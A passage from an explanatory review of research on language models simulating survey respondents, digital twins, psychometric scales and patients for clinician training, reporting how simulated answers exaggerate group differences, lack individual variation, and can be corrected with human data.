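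The size of the typical exaggeration is less certain. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys but the models' figures from only about 100 respondents per question, and small samples make groups look more different than they are. If seven groups of 14 people all had evenly divided opinions, the gap between the highest and lowest group would average about 36 points by chance. With 100 people in seven groups, η² would average about 6% even if group membership made no difference. That is large compared with the typical excess of 3 to 10 percentage points on the US questions, though it can't explain the 67% for banks.

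*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) avoided this problem by using 14,000 respondents from 28 European countries and simulating one answer per respondent to each of 15 questions. It measured how much variation in answers the persona's details accounted for, relative to the total variation in human answers. The figure was 0.19 for people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Respondents' personal values, which were included in the personas, accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in the models' answers but about a third in people's.

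The simulated answers also followed about five independent patterns across the 15 questions, while people's answers followed nearly ten. When the researchers removed the most influential detail from a persona, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Running the same persona repeatedly added only 12% of the variation seen among real people with the same details, so more runs do not restore the missing disagreement.

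Chen and colleagues write that models exaggerate groups rather than flatten them, but by "flatten" they mean making different groups alike. Their results are still compatible with models making members of the same group more alike, because that also raises η².

### Giving each persona its own disagreements

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tried to repair this within-group structure. They first measured the problem on three US political surveys. The table shows each statistic for one of these surveys, divided by its value for real people, so 1 is a perfect match.

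| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Real voters often disagree with their party on particular issues, especially if they don't follow politics closely. The personas mostly followed the party line on everything. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, did worst, but it answered all the questions in one reply, so its earlier answers could have influenced later ones. The other two answered each question separately.

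Raising the temperature or asking for mixed views can lower these correlations, but mainly by making each persona less consistent. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1% of the time, while Qwen personas with these adjustments switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. A researcher tracking a panel of these personas would see opinions change even when no event had caused it.

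Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting differences from other members of its party. Software randomly assigns it a level of interest in politics and priorities among six values, such as tradition or security. It also assigns views on some issues that are more liberal or more conservative than those of most people with similar politics. Personas with little interest in politics hold such views on about four in five issues, and the most interested hold none.

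The model then gives a probability for each answer. To keep the persona consistent, software makes the more likely answers even more likely by raising each probability to the power of 1/0.15 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This turns a 60–40 split into about 94–6. Finally, the software shifts the answers to match real survey results for the whole sample and for each party.

The method improved consistency and the correlations between answers. With Qwen, the new personas switched sides 7.4% of the time. Bang and colleagues scored the simulated correlations by their total distance from the human ones. Two samples of real people were 1.10 apart. When all methods were about 90% as consistent as people, the new personas scored 1.65 on the survey in the table, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. They had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model, although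 one lead was small (0.54 against 0.60). With GPT-6.1 Sol, a simple instruction to hold mixed views worked better once the researchers had matched the results for each party.

The last step limits what the method can be used for. The simulation gets the party averages right because the researchers put them in, so the method can't show what Republicans think about a question that no survey has asked them. The averages can come from an older survey, and results from 2022 worked well for simulating the 2024 General Social Survey, but real people still had to answer the same questions.

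The software also assigns the disagreements at random, so the amount of disagreement becomes more realistic, but the results don't show which Democrats disagree with their party or why. With Qwen, adjusting ordinary personas' answers numerically by the same differences worked nearly as well as putting the differences in the prompt (1.74 against 1.65). The numerical adjustments hardly helped with Gemma, so that model did contribute something by turning the descriptions into answers.

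The new personas still react too strongly to messages. In a real experiment, news stories about topics such as crime shifted people's views on related government spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was 0.64 for ordinary Qwen personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones. With Gemma, it fell from 0.45 to 0.31. A campaign that tested its messages on the new personas would expect roughly three to five times the effect seen in real people.

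## When simulated answers can support a scientific finding

Researchers who want to learn something new from simulated respondents usually argue that, because the model's answers matched people's on questions where the human answers were known, its answer to a similar new question is evidence about people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes many studies that reason this way. In one, models reproduced known results from trust games, where a player decides how much money to hand to a partner, and the researchers concluded that they could use models to study human trust more broadly.

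### Did the model really match people?

Economists have written about trust games for decades, so a model's training data may include the results it appears to predict. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that compared models with people, and Hullman and colleagues note that only one of those studies used new scenarios. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a model with public training data or by testing it on experiments newer than its training data. But the models that imitate people best tend to be commercial ones with secret training data.

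Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that testing a model on experiments it was trained on can be misleading. They tested a model that other researchers had trained further on people's answers in 170 experiments. The model explained 7.6% of the differences between people who answered the same question in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 experiments left out of its training. An ordinary model explained 1.8% in the same 40.

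Researchers also choose the model, the wording of the persona, the temperature and the answer format. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that such choices can change the results substantially. Suppose a simulation predicts the direction of an effect no better than chance, and a researcher tries 20 prompts on ten known effects. Each prompt has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight directions right. If the prompts are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one will do so. If the researcher reported only that prompt, the simulation would seem to work.

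Researchers can check simulated answers by defining a set of scenarios, such as every combination of players and stakes in a game, and testing a random sample of them on people. They use part of the sample to choose the prompt and the rest to estimate its accuracy. The estimate then holds for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but it doesn't apply to other games.

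A model may also match human results because it tends to produce effects whether or not people show them. The largest comparison Hullman and colleagues discuss covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Published experiments mostly report effects, so a model with this tendency will match most of the literature.

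### Is the new question similar?

Researchers judge which questions are similar from their experience with people. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that people would find just as easy. The topic can matter too. In the comparison of 156 experiments, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the experiments concerned socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

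### Accurate answers can still give a wrong estimate

Even if the model's answers to the new question are close to people's, they can be wrong in a way that creates a false finding. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give an average of $20 to a charity, but a model overestimates Democrats' donations by $2 and underestimates Republicans' by $2. With equal numbers in each party, its overall average is right, but it shows a $4 gap between the parties that doesn't exist. Adding more simulated people would only make the false gap more statistically significant.

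This kind of error is common because simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Hullman and colleagues also cite a simulation of a related task, in which a model labels data for researchers. Labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

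A researcher who replaces people entirely with a model therefore has to show that the model was not trained on the study's scenarios and that its errors do not distort the quantity of interest. Showing the latter normally requires human answers to the new question, and a researcher with enough of those would not need the simulation.

### Piloting a study and confirming a result

Exploratory research looks for ideas worth testing, while confirmatory research tests a stated hypothesis or estimates an effect. Hullman and colleagues accept weaker evidence for exploratory use because the final study will still use human participants. A researcher might use simulated respondents to find a confusing question, check that a questionnaire skips to the right page, or choose which of 30 messages to try on real voters. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher wastes some time or money, or drops a good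 idea, but does not publish a false result about people.

The simulation still has to be better than guessing, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which ten would work. If the simulation produced effects at the highest rates in the comparison of 156 experiments, it would pick out about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. Only 10% of the selected ideas would work, the same share as before. (Many models did better than these worst-case rates, and a non-significant result among people doesn't prove that an effect is absent.)

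Some researchers suggest using simulations only to rank effects, since models exaggerate their size. But small effects remain a problem. In four simulated social interactions, such as bargaining over a mug, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Hullman and colleagues want laboratories to publish how they used simulations to plan studies, along with the final human results, so that others can learn how reliable the rankings are.

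For confirmatory research, they recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones, a method they call statistical calibration.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the public supports a policy. The researcher asks 200 randomly chosen people, and 52% support it. The model answers as each of those 200 people, and 62% of its answers are supportive. It also answers as 10,000 other members of the public, and 60% of those answers are supportive.

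The model overestimated support among the 200 people by 10 points, so the simplest correction subtracts 10 points from 60% to give 50%. A more general formula is

corrected estimate = H − λ × (M₁ − M₂)

where H is the human average, M₁ is the model's average for the same people and M₂ is its average for the larger simulated sample. Setting λ to 1 gives 52 − (62 − 60) = 50%, as before. Setting it to 0 ignores the model. Statistical software can choose the value of λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

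The best λ depends on how strongly the model's answers correlate with those of individual people. If the correlation is 0.3, the best λ in this example is also about 0.3.

| Method | Estimated support | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated answers alone | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| 200 people alone | 52% | ±6.9 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 50% | ±8.2 points |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.3) | 51.4% | ±6.6 points |

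The simulated answers have the smallest margin of error, but that margin covers only random variation, not the model's bias. Full correction removes the bias on average, but its estimate is less precise than one from the 200 people alone. Tuned correction is slightly more precise than the 200 people alone, equivalent to asking 219 people. The 10,000 simulated answers therefore add about as much precision as 19 more human answers. If the correlation between simulated and human answers were 0.8, tuned correction would be equivalent to asking about 537 people.

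Published gains have been small. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study used 100 human responses to correct simulations of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. A small gain can still matter in an expensive health study, but in many projects recruiting a few more people would be simpler.

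For the correction to work, the simulated people must come from the same population as the real ones or be reweighted to match it, and the model must not have trained on the human sample. The sample must also be large enough to give a stable estimate of the model's bias. Because real people must answer the same question as the simulated ones, the method can't correct simulations of people whom nobody can survey, such as voters in the past.

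### Personas built from a person's own answers

A model that predicted individuals better would make this correction more useful. Researchers have therefore built digital personas, also called digital twins, from the records of particular people.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 pre-2023 information about 500 members of a long-running Dutch survey panel and had the models predict those people's later answers. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 gave the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time with no persona, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's past answers plus the most relevant ones. The best result from any model was 53.6%.

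The personas improved the distribution of answers more. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4's distance from the human distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.31. Some of this improvement was almost automatic, because the model without personas received the same prompt 500 times, so its answers were likely to vary little. The simulated respondents also failed to form the same clusters as the real ones, so a company using them to divide its customers into types would probably get the wrong types.

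The personas were most accurate for questions on which people mostly agreed and for people whose answers followed common patterns. In these cases, a researcher could also do well by guessing the most common answer, but Jia and colleagues did not include that guess as a baseline.

### Why more detail helps so little

On four datasets, Ahn and colleagues compared models' predictions of a person's answer with the average answer other people gave to the same question. The average was more accurate on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, although it used no information about the person.

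Ordinary accuracy scores hide this problem. If half of a group rates a film 70 out of 100 and the other half rates it 90, predicting 80 for everyone is never off by more than 10 points. The prediction looks good but doesn't distinguish anyone from anyone else. (The average does have an unfair advantage, since it requires real answers to the question. A researcher with an entirely new question wouldn't have it.)

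Ahn and colleagues measured what personas add by subtracting each question's average and studying the remaining differences. Suppose people rate jazz 60 on average and Ana rates it 85. Of the 25-point difference, 5 points might come from Ana's habit of giving high ratings, 15 from a lasting love of jazz, and 5 from a passing mood. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, general rating habits accounted for 6.4% of the variation in these differences, lasting reactions to particular questions for 54.8%, and changes between the two occasions for 38.8%.

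The model recovered about a tenth of the lasting, question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of it, so much of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

Richer personas help less than hoped partly because a persona describes someone in general, while most of what is stable and distinctive in a person's answers depends on the question. Knowing someone's age, personality and attitude to financial risk may reveal little about their taste in music. On ten questions about support for policies, the model's predictions captured question-specific reactions that accounted for 13.4% of the variation, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions.

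Missing information is probably only part of the explanation. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed 18 of the 19 digital-twin experiments in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). GPT-4.1 given an empty persona explained 0.1% of the differences between people. It explained 2.2% when given demographic facts and 4.4% when given each person's full survey record. A simple regression using the same full records explained 9.0%. The regression had also learned from other participants' answers to each question, but its success shows that the records contained useful information that GPT-4.1 did not use.

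Training GPT-4.1 further on people's answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers, but the predictions captured less of what was specific to each question than before. The model also more often predicted unusual answers for the wrong people.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

The strongest favourable evidence is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their life stories and their views on society. They then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games played for real money and five psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, to show how consistent their own answers were.

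In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's survey answers from different kinds of information. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
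| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for finding that its agents were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. The combined personas now reach 92% on that measure. Guessing the most common answer already gives 75%, so a more informative result is that the combined personas closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. They also roughly halved most of the distortions that demographic personas cause, such as too little variation.

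These results are better than those of Ahn and colleagues, probably because the information was more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the answers to about one question in ten still appeared in the interviews, and the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from them. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

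In the economic games, where the interviews were less informative about what people would do, the extra detail in the combined personas didn't improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the combined personas, 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

The psychology experiments are the closest test of confirmatory use. Experiments with larger effects among people also had larger simulated effects (a correlation of 0.92, but across only five experiments). However, the combined personas exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic personas. A researcher who planned a study around such inflated effects would recruit far too few people, as in Bisbee and colleagues' example of hostility between the parties.

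One experiment had no significant effect among people. The demographic personas and the personas based on survey answers each produced a significant effect, but in opposite directions. The interview and combined personas correctly produced no significant effect.

Park and colleagues don't claim that simulated answers can replace human ones. They added the combined personas after registering their original plan. Several of them also have a financial interest in companies that simulate people, which they founded or invested in after the data collection and initial analyses. The interviews are expensive, with each participant receiving $60, so the method makes most sense when researchers will ask the same simulated people many different questions.

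### Plausible answers and invalid scales

Psychologists usually measure a trait with a scale, a set of questions whose answers they combine into one score. Construct validity is evidence that the score measures the intended trait. For example, a common scale for work engagement covers vigour, dedication and absorption. Answers to the vigour questions should correlate with each other, the three parts should remain distinguishable, and the total score should correlate with job performance about as strongly as theory and earlier data suggest.

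A simulated score can look normal and still fail these tests. A simulated manager might score 5.6 out of 7 for engagement, 4.2 out of 5 for attitudes to change and 4.3 out of 5 for performance, as a real manager could. But if the model treated the profile as that of a good employee and gave favourable answers throughout, the engagement score measures general favourability. Standard checks of whether the answers agree with one another would give excellent results, because all the answers come from the same overall impression.

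Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found signs of this in 37 models. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions on attitudes to change, engagement and performance. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, role and sector, and answered the same questions. By a common test, a third of the pairs of subscales overlapped too much to count as separate traits in the human data, compared with two-thirds on average in the simulated data.

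Such overlap can lead researchers to publish explanations of behaviour that real people's answers do not support. Real employees with better attitudes to change tended to be more engaged, and more engaged employees tended to perform better. The indirect effect of attitude on performance is the product of these two steps, 0.42 × 0.39, or about 0.16. In the data simulated by five models, it was between 0.69 and 1.19. Seven other indirect effects were not significant among the real employees, but four of them were significant in the simulated data.

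The models did better at reproducing the difference between managers and non-managers. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager shifted the simulated answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the models' performance, because they could recall at most 4.7% of the questions word for word.

But a statistical program with no language model did as well as the best of the 37. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to the other 163 employees' answers and used it to generate 100 new respondents. On their overall measure of similarity to the human data, the program scored 0.82, the best language model 0.81, and the 100 employees' real answers 0.89. The program had the advantage of real answers to the same questions. Still, a researcher who has already surveyed 163 people would gain little from adding a language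 model. The findings come from one small sample during the first COVID-19 lockdown, when attitudes to change may have been unusual.

Comparing simulated people with real ones also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test whether the same questions go together in each group, whether each question is as closely related to the trait in one group as in the other, and whether the same level of the trait leads to the same average answer. Suppose moderately engaged employees choose 4 out of 7 on average, but a model playing moderately engaged employees chooses 5. The simulated employees would then seem more engaged than the real ones, even if the two groups differed only in how they used the scale.

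Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to check invariance but left it out because the calculation did not work reliably on the shorter subscales. In a simpler comparison, they gave models the same profiles in English instead of Lithuanian, and the average answer to a question shifted by 0.26 points, about five times as much as between repeated runs in one language. A researcher who simulated British employees in English and Lithuanian ones in Lithuanian could mistake that shift for a difference between the countries.

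## Simulated patients for training and testing clinicians

Medical and nursing schools have long hired actors to play patients so that students can practise without risking harm to real patients. Language models can play the same role at any hour and at little cost. Developers also use simulated patients to answer questions from the clinical AI systems they are testing. In both uses the patient is a simulation persona, so it should behave as real patients do.

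### How a simulated patient works

Patient-Ψ (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) is a practice tool for trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats distress by changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. Two clinical psychologists wrote its 106 invented cases, drawing on summaries of therapy transcripts. Each case is a diagram that links a patient's history, beliefs and ways of coping to one situation, and to the thoughts, emotions and behaviour that follow. GPT-4 simulates the patient using a prompt that contains this diagram and one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, rambling or eager to please. The trainee interviews the simulated patient, fills in a blank diagram and compares it with the original.

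*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tests clinical AI on simulated patients built from 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners. GPT-4o mini plays the patient, with added traits such as impatience or a poor memory. The AI doctor can question and examine the patient and order tests, then must either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most accurate diagnoses (70% correct) but failed to refer 67% of the patients who needed a specialist.

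*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients from 1,193 psychiatric records. Its software splits each record into memories by topic and gives the model only those relevant to the current question, so the patient doesn't recite a whole medical history at once.

### Plausibility and fidelity

A simulated patient is plausible if someone who reads one conversation finds it believable. A set of simulated patients has fidelity if, as a group, it resembles real patients in its range of symptoms, the differences between individuals and their reactions to what a clinician does. If a set consisted of 100 copies of one well-written patient, 100 clinicians who each read one conversation might all find it believable, but a student who practised on the whole set would not encounter the differences between real patients.

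Most published checks measure plausibility. Chen and colleagues asked two senior physicians to audit 32 conversations. For each statement by the simulated patient, the physicians judged whether a real patient could have said it and whether it agreed with the medical record. The simulated patients did well on both, and the physicians largely agreed with each other.

In Yang and colleagues' survey, 22 psychiatrists, psychologists and medical trainees rated MentalHospital 3.88 out of 5 on average. That average covers the whole system, including its suitability for training, which was rated highest. In a separate test of the simulated patients alone, they scored 2.12 for realism and 1.92 for distinctiveness when a plain prompt gave the model only the record, and 4.17 and 3.87 with the full method.

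These audits show that a carefully built simulated patient can keep to a record and sound like a person, but nobody tested whether a set of simulated patients varies as much as a set of real ones. Using real records should help, since the combinations of symptoms then come from real people.

### Four patients with the same score

*The Average Patient* (2026) tests fidelity by comparing simulated and real answers to symptom questionnaires. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. The four invented patients in this table all score 12, which counts as moderate depression.

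| Symptom | Real patient A | Real patient B | Simulated patient C | Simulated patient D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest in things | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Appetite problems | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
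| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The differences between A and B across the nine symptoms add up to 12 points, while those between the simulated patients, C and D, add up to 2. A sleeps badly and is exhausted but doesn't feel like a failure, whereas B feels like a failure nearly every day but eats normally. C and D each have a little of every symptom. Either C or D could be believable alone, and comparing total scores would not reveal a problem. But a trainee who met only patients like them would get no practice in finding out which symptoms a patient doesn't have.

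The study made this comparison for 17 models and eight questionnaires, covering problems such as depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. A typical prompt told the model that it was a person living with moderate depression. The study compared simulated and real answers only when their total scores were equal, so that differences in overall severity could not affect the result.

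Simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people. At least 99% of simulated patients with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24 had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with roughly half of real people with totals in that range. Most of the real answers came from general surveys, but the gap was similar for 2,359 older adults in China entering a trial of depression care. Researchers have found the same reduced variation in simulated survey respondents.

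### The information budget and the average patient

Simulated patients can differ from one another for two reasons: their prompts differ, or chance leads the model to answer the same prompt differently. *The Average Patient* treats these as an information budget:

H(answers) ≤ I(prompt; answers) + Σ H(each answer | prompt)

H measures unpredictability in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. I measures how much information from the prompt reaches the answers. If each prompt names one of four severities, it can contribute at most 2 bits, because two coin tosses are enough to pick one of four options.

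The rest has to come from chance, but the models' answers to a given prompt vary little. On the PHQ-9, the unpredictability of a single answer to a given prompt averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, this is equivalent to at most 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers to one prompt for a model, and at most about 1,300 to 12,500 sets for people.

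The average-patient hypothesis predicts that a model given only a diagnosis of moderate depression will answer each question at the level typical of moderate depression. All nine PHQ-9 questions concern core symptoms of depression, so the simulated patient would have all of them. If the typical answer is 2, the total is 18, which is above the questionnaire's range of 10 to 14 for moderate depression. The models' median total was 17.

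The hypothesis fits mild depression less well, since it predicts a total of 9 and the median was 12. The models may treat "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually goes with a score of at least 10. But the hypothesis does explain why the models underreported some unusual symptoms, such as fainting, which the average patient doesn't have. Only 21% of simulated patients reported fainting on a questionnaire about physical symptoms, compared with 76% of people with the same totals.

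Adding randomness is a poor way to make simulated answers more varied. In real people, certain symptoms tend to occur together. When the researchers added enough noise to match the variety of real answers, most of these patterns disappeared.

Adding information to the prompt helped more, especially information about symptoms. With a one-line prompt, the median model showed 16% of the variation found among real people. Adding a biography that didn't mention symptoms raised this to 23%, and adding five real people's completed questionnaires raised it to 48%. Patients from two published simulators reached about 40%. Larger models did not reliably show more variation, and none of the 52 configurations exceeded 57%.

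### People who fake an illness

Perhaps anyone who pretends to be ill would claim a bit of every symptom. *The Average Patient* checks this with data from an earlier study of university students. Researchers told 39 uninjured students that an injury would lower their tuition fees, and asked them to fake one on a 20-question scale of post-traumatic symptoms. The study also included 69 students who had really been injured.

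At equal totals, the fakers answered "not at all" 90% as often as the injured students, a difference that could be due to chance. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 37% as often. People imitating a patient left out nearly as many symptoms as real patients did, so imitation alone doesn't explain the models' answers. However, this is one small study of students, and trained actors might answer differently.

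### When the simulated patient makes the AI doctor look wrong

Too little variation can also spoil a test of clinical AI. The researchers built an assessment agent that interviews simulated patients about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and rates each one. They gave some patients only a level of depression severity and others a real person's PHQ-9 answers as private background.

Only the simulated patients with real answers could reveal the difference between the researchers' agent and one that skipped the interview and reported every symptom for every patient. The patients who knew only their severity lacked at most 0.3% of the first eight symptoms, so an agent that skipped the interview would be almost perfect on them. On the patients with real answers, it would be correct on 81% of symptoms, compared with 96% to 98% for the researchers' agent.

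The agent's severity ratings were also misleading. It put 42% to 61% of the patients with real answers in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of the others. Much of that gap comes from the patients. If a patient with "moderate" depression describes severe symptoms, a competent agent will rate the depression as severe, and the test will count this as a mistake. Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts and showed a similar gap, correctly placing 56% of the patients with real answers and 35% of the others.

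Giving simulated patients real patients' answers restored half to two-thirds of the variation in those answers. Some variation was still lost because the models overstated mild symptoms. When a simulated patient was supposed to have a symptom on "several days", the students rated it as more frequent 75% of the time. Symptom profiles generated by a statistical model worked about as well as real ones, which could help where privacy rules prevent the use of patients' data.

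The interviews followed a fixed script, and the researchers used only the patient descriptions from the published simulators, without the software that normally runs the conversations. A complete simulator might therefore do better.

### Stable but too ill

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, compared simulated patients with the real patients they were based on. They gave six models five published case descriptions and asked the models to complete a standard eating disorder questionnaire as each patient. The real patients' scores, which were left out of the prompts, ranged from 2.64 to 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 6.

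The models were very consistent, giving the same answer to 30% of the questions in all 50 runs per condition. But their average score was 0.7 to 1.8 points too high, depending on the model. The most severe case scored about right, while the mildest scored between 4.08 and 5.37 instead of 2.64. The models varied their answers about dieting from case to case, but their answers about body dissatisfaction and weight were at or near the maximum in every case. Haase and colleagues describe moderate illness as the models' "missing middle".

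Consistency is useful in an exam, where every student should meet the same patient, but these models consistently overstated how ill the patients were. A student who learned from them might fail to recognise a milder eating disorder or might underrate its severity. The study has only five cases. Published descriptions may dwell on the most striking symptoms, which could account for some of the excess, but the models gave nearly the same scores when the prompt contained only a diagnosis, basic facts and the frequency of behaviours such as bingeing.

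In longer conversations, the scores of four out of five models rose further, but only by 0.08 to 0.22 points.

### Model judges and mental health professionals

Developers often ask another model to rate how realistic a simulated patient is, which is cheaper than hiring clinicians. In Wang and colleagues' study, 20 experts found Patient-Ψ more realistic than GPT-4 prompted with a general description of a patient with depression or anxiety. One expert said that talking to the prompted GPT-4 was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". But when GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B acted as judges, they tended to rate the prompted GPT-4 as more realistic than Patient-Ψ.

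Only Patient-Ψ had different ways of talking and showed the diagram afterwards, so the experts probably knew which system they were using, and this could have influenced their ratings. Still, GPT-4 was good at the narrower task of identifying the beliefs and emotions that a conversation reflected, though it could do this without recognising how a patient talks about their problems.

Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, cite this disagreement as a reason to measure specific behaviour instead of asking a judge for an overall rating. They compared simulated depressed patients with people in 1,398 conversations, using seven models and two ways of building patients. The people averaged 18 words per turn, and the simulated patients 64 to 319. Over 40% of the people were still describing their problems without much insight after 16 turns, whereas most simulated patients had begun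 to reflect or improve by about the third turn. The simulated patients also differed less from one another in the range of words they used.

A trainee could learn from such patients that one or two good questions bring a breakthrough. But about two-thirds of the human conversations were online chats between crowdworkers, where short messages are normal, and the rest included acted sessions. The simulated patients also talked to an AI counsellor, which may have hurried them. The comparison therefore doesn't show exactly how much these patients differ from real therapy patients.

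The benchmark's rankings agreed with the majority view of mental health professionals on 92% of simulator pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.82). These pairs were easy to compare because the two simulators were at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. The professionals saw only the first three patient messages, so their agreement supports the findings about style more than those about quick recovery.

Models can still be useful judges of narrower questions. With precise definitions, a model labelled the emotional tone of messages as the professionals did 85% of the time. Training on specialists' judgements can also help. When Yang and colleagues had a general model rate the doctor's side of conversations, it matched the specialists' exact score only 22.5% of the time, but a version trained for the task matched it 72.5% of the time. The general model appears to have been small, with 8 billion parameters,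 so larger models may need less training.

### Do simulated patients improve counsellors' skills?

A simulated patient can be useful for training without being perfectly realistic. Louie, Shah and colleagues tested this with 94 novice counsellors in a randomised study, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025). Each counsellor chatted by text with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes and then chatted with a third for 10 minutes. During the practice, one group could also read AI feedback on their messages, with suggested alternatives.

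Software then measured how often the counsellors used each skill well, or made poor suggestions, in the chats before and after practice. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with asterisks for statistically significant results. A reflection is a reply that restates what the patient has expressed.

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice and feedback | Difference between groups |
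|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 | 15.0* |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7* | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6* | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Counsellors who received feedback improved their reflections and questions, by amounts that Louie and colleagues compare to the effects of human supervision during role-play. But they did not improve significantly more on either skill than counsellors who practised without feedback. Feedback helped most clearly with empathy, which fell sharply in the group that received none.

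One possible reason for the fall is that the patients reacted no differently to empathetic replies than to other replies, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to keep offering empathy. By contrast, the patients were prompted to resist advice, so counsellors in both groups learned to give less of it. The final patient was also less open about emotions than the earlier ones, which may explain part of the fall but not the difference between the groups.

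At least 88 of the 94 counsellors rated each simulated patient as authentic. If Louie and colleagues' explanation is right, a simulated patient can convince almost everyone and still teach a bad habit, because it lacks a reaction that real patients would have. One participant did find the constant refusals odd, and remarked that most real people would eventually pretend to like a suggestion just to end the discussion.

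The counsellors' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Those who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, while their empathy declined. This weakens the evidence that Patient-Ψ works as a training tool, because its trainees rated their own improvement and were not tested on their skills.

The study had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether simulated patients are better than ordinary role-play. The final test also used a simulated patient, so some of the improvement may be specific to talking with one. Louie and colleagues propose longer studies that compare AI practice with classroom training over a whole course. Those studies would also have to test counsellors with real patients, or at least human actors, to find out whether the skills carry over.

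## Simulated students for training and testing teachers

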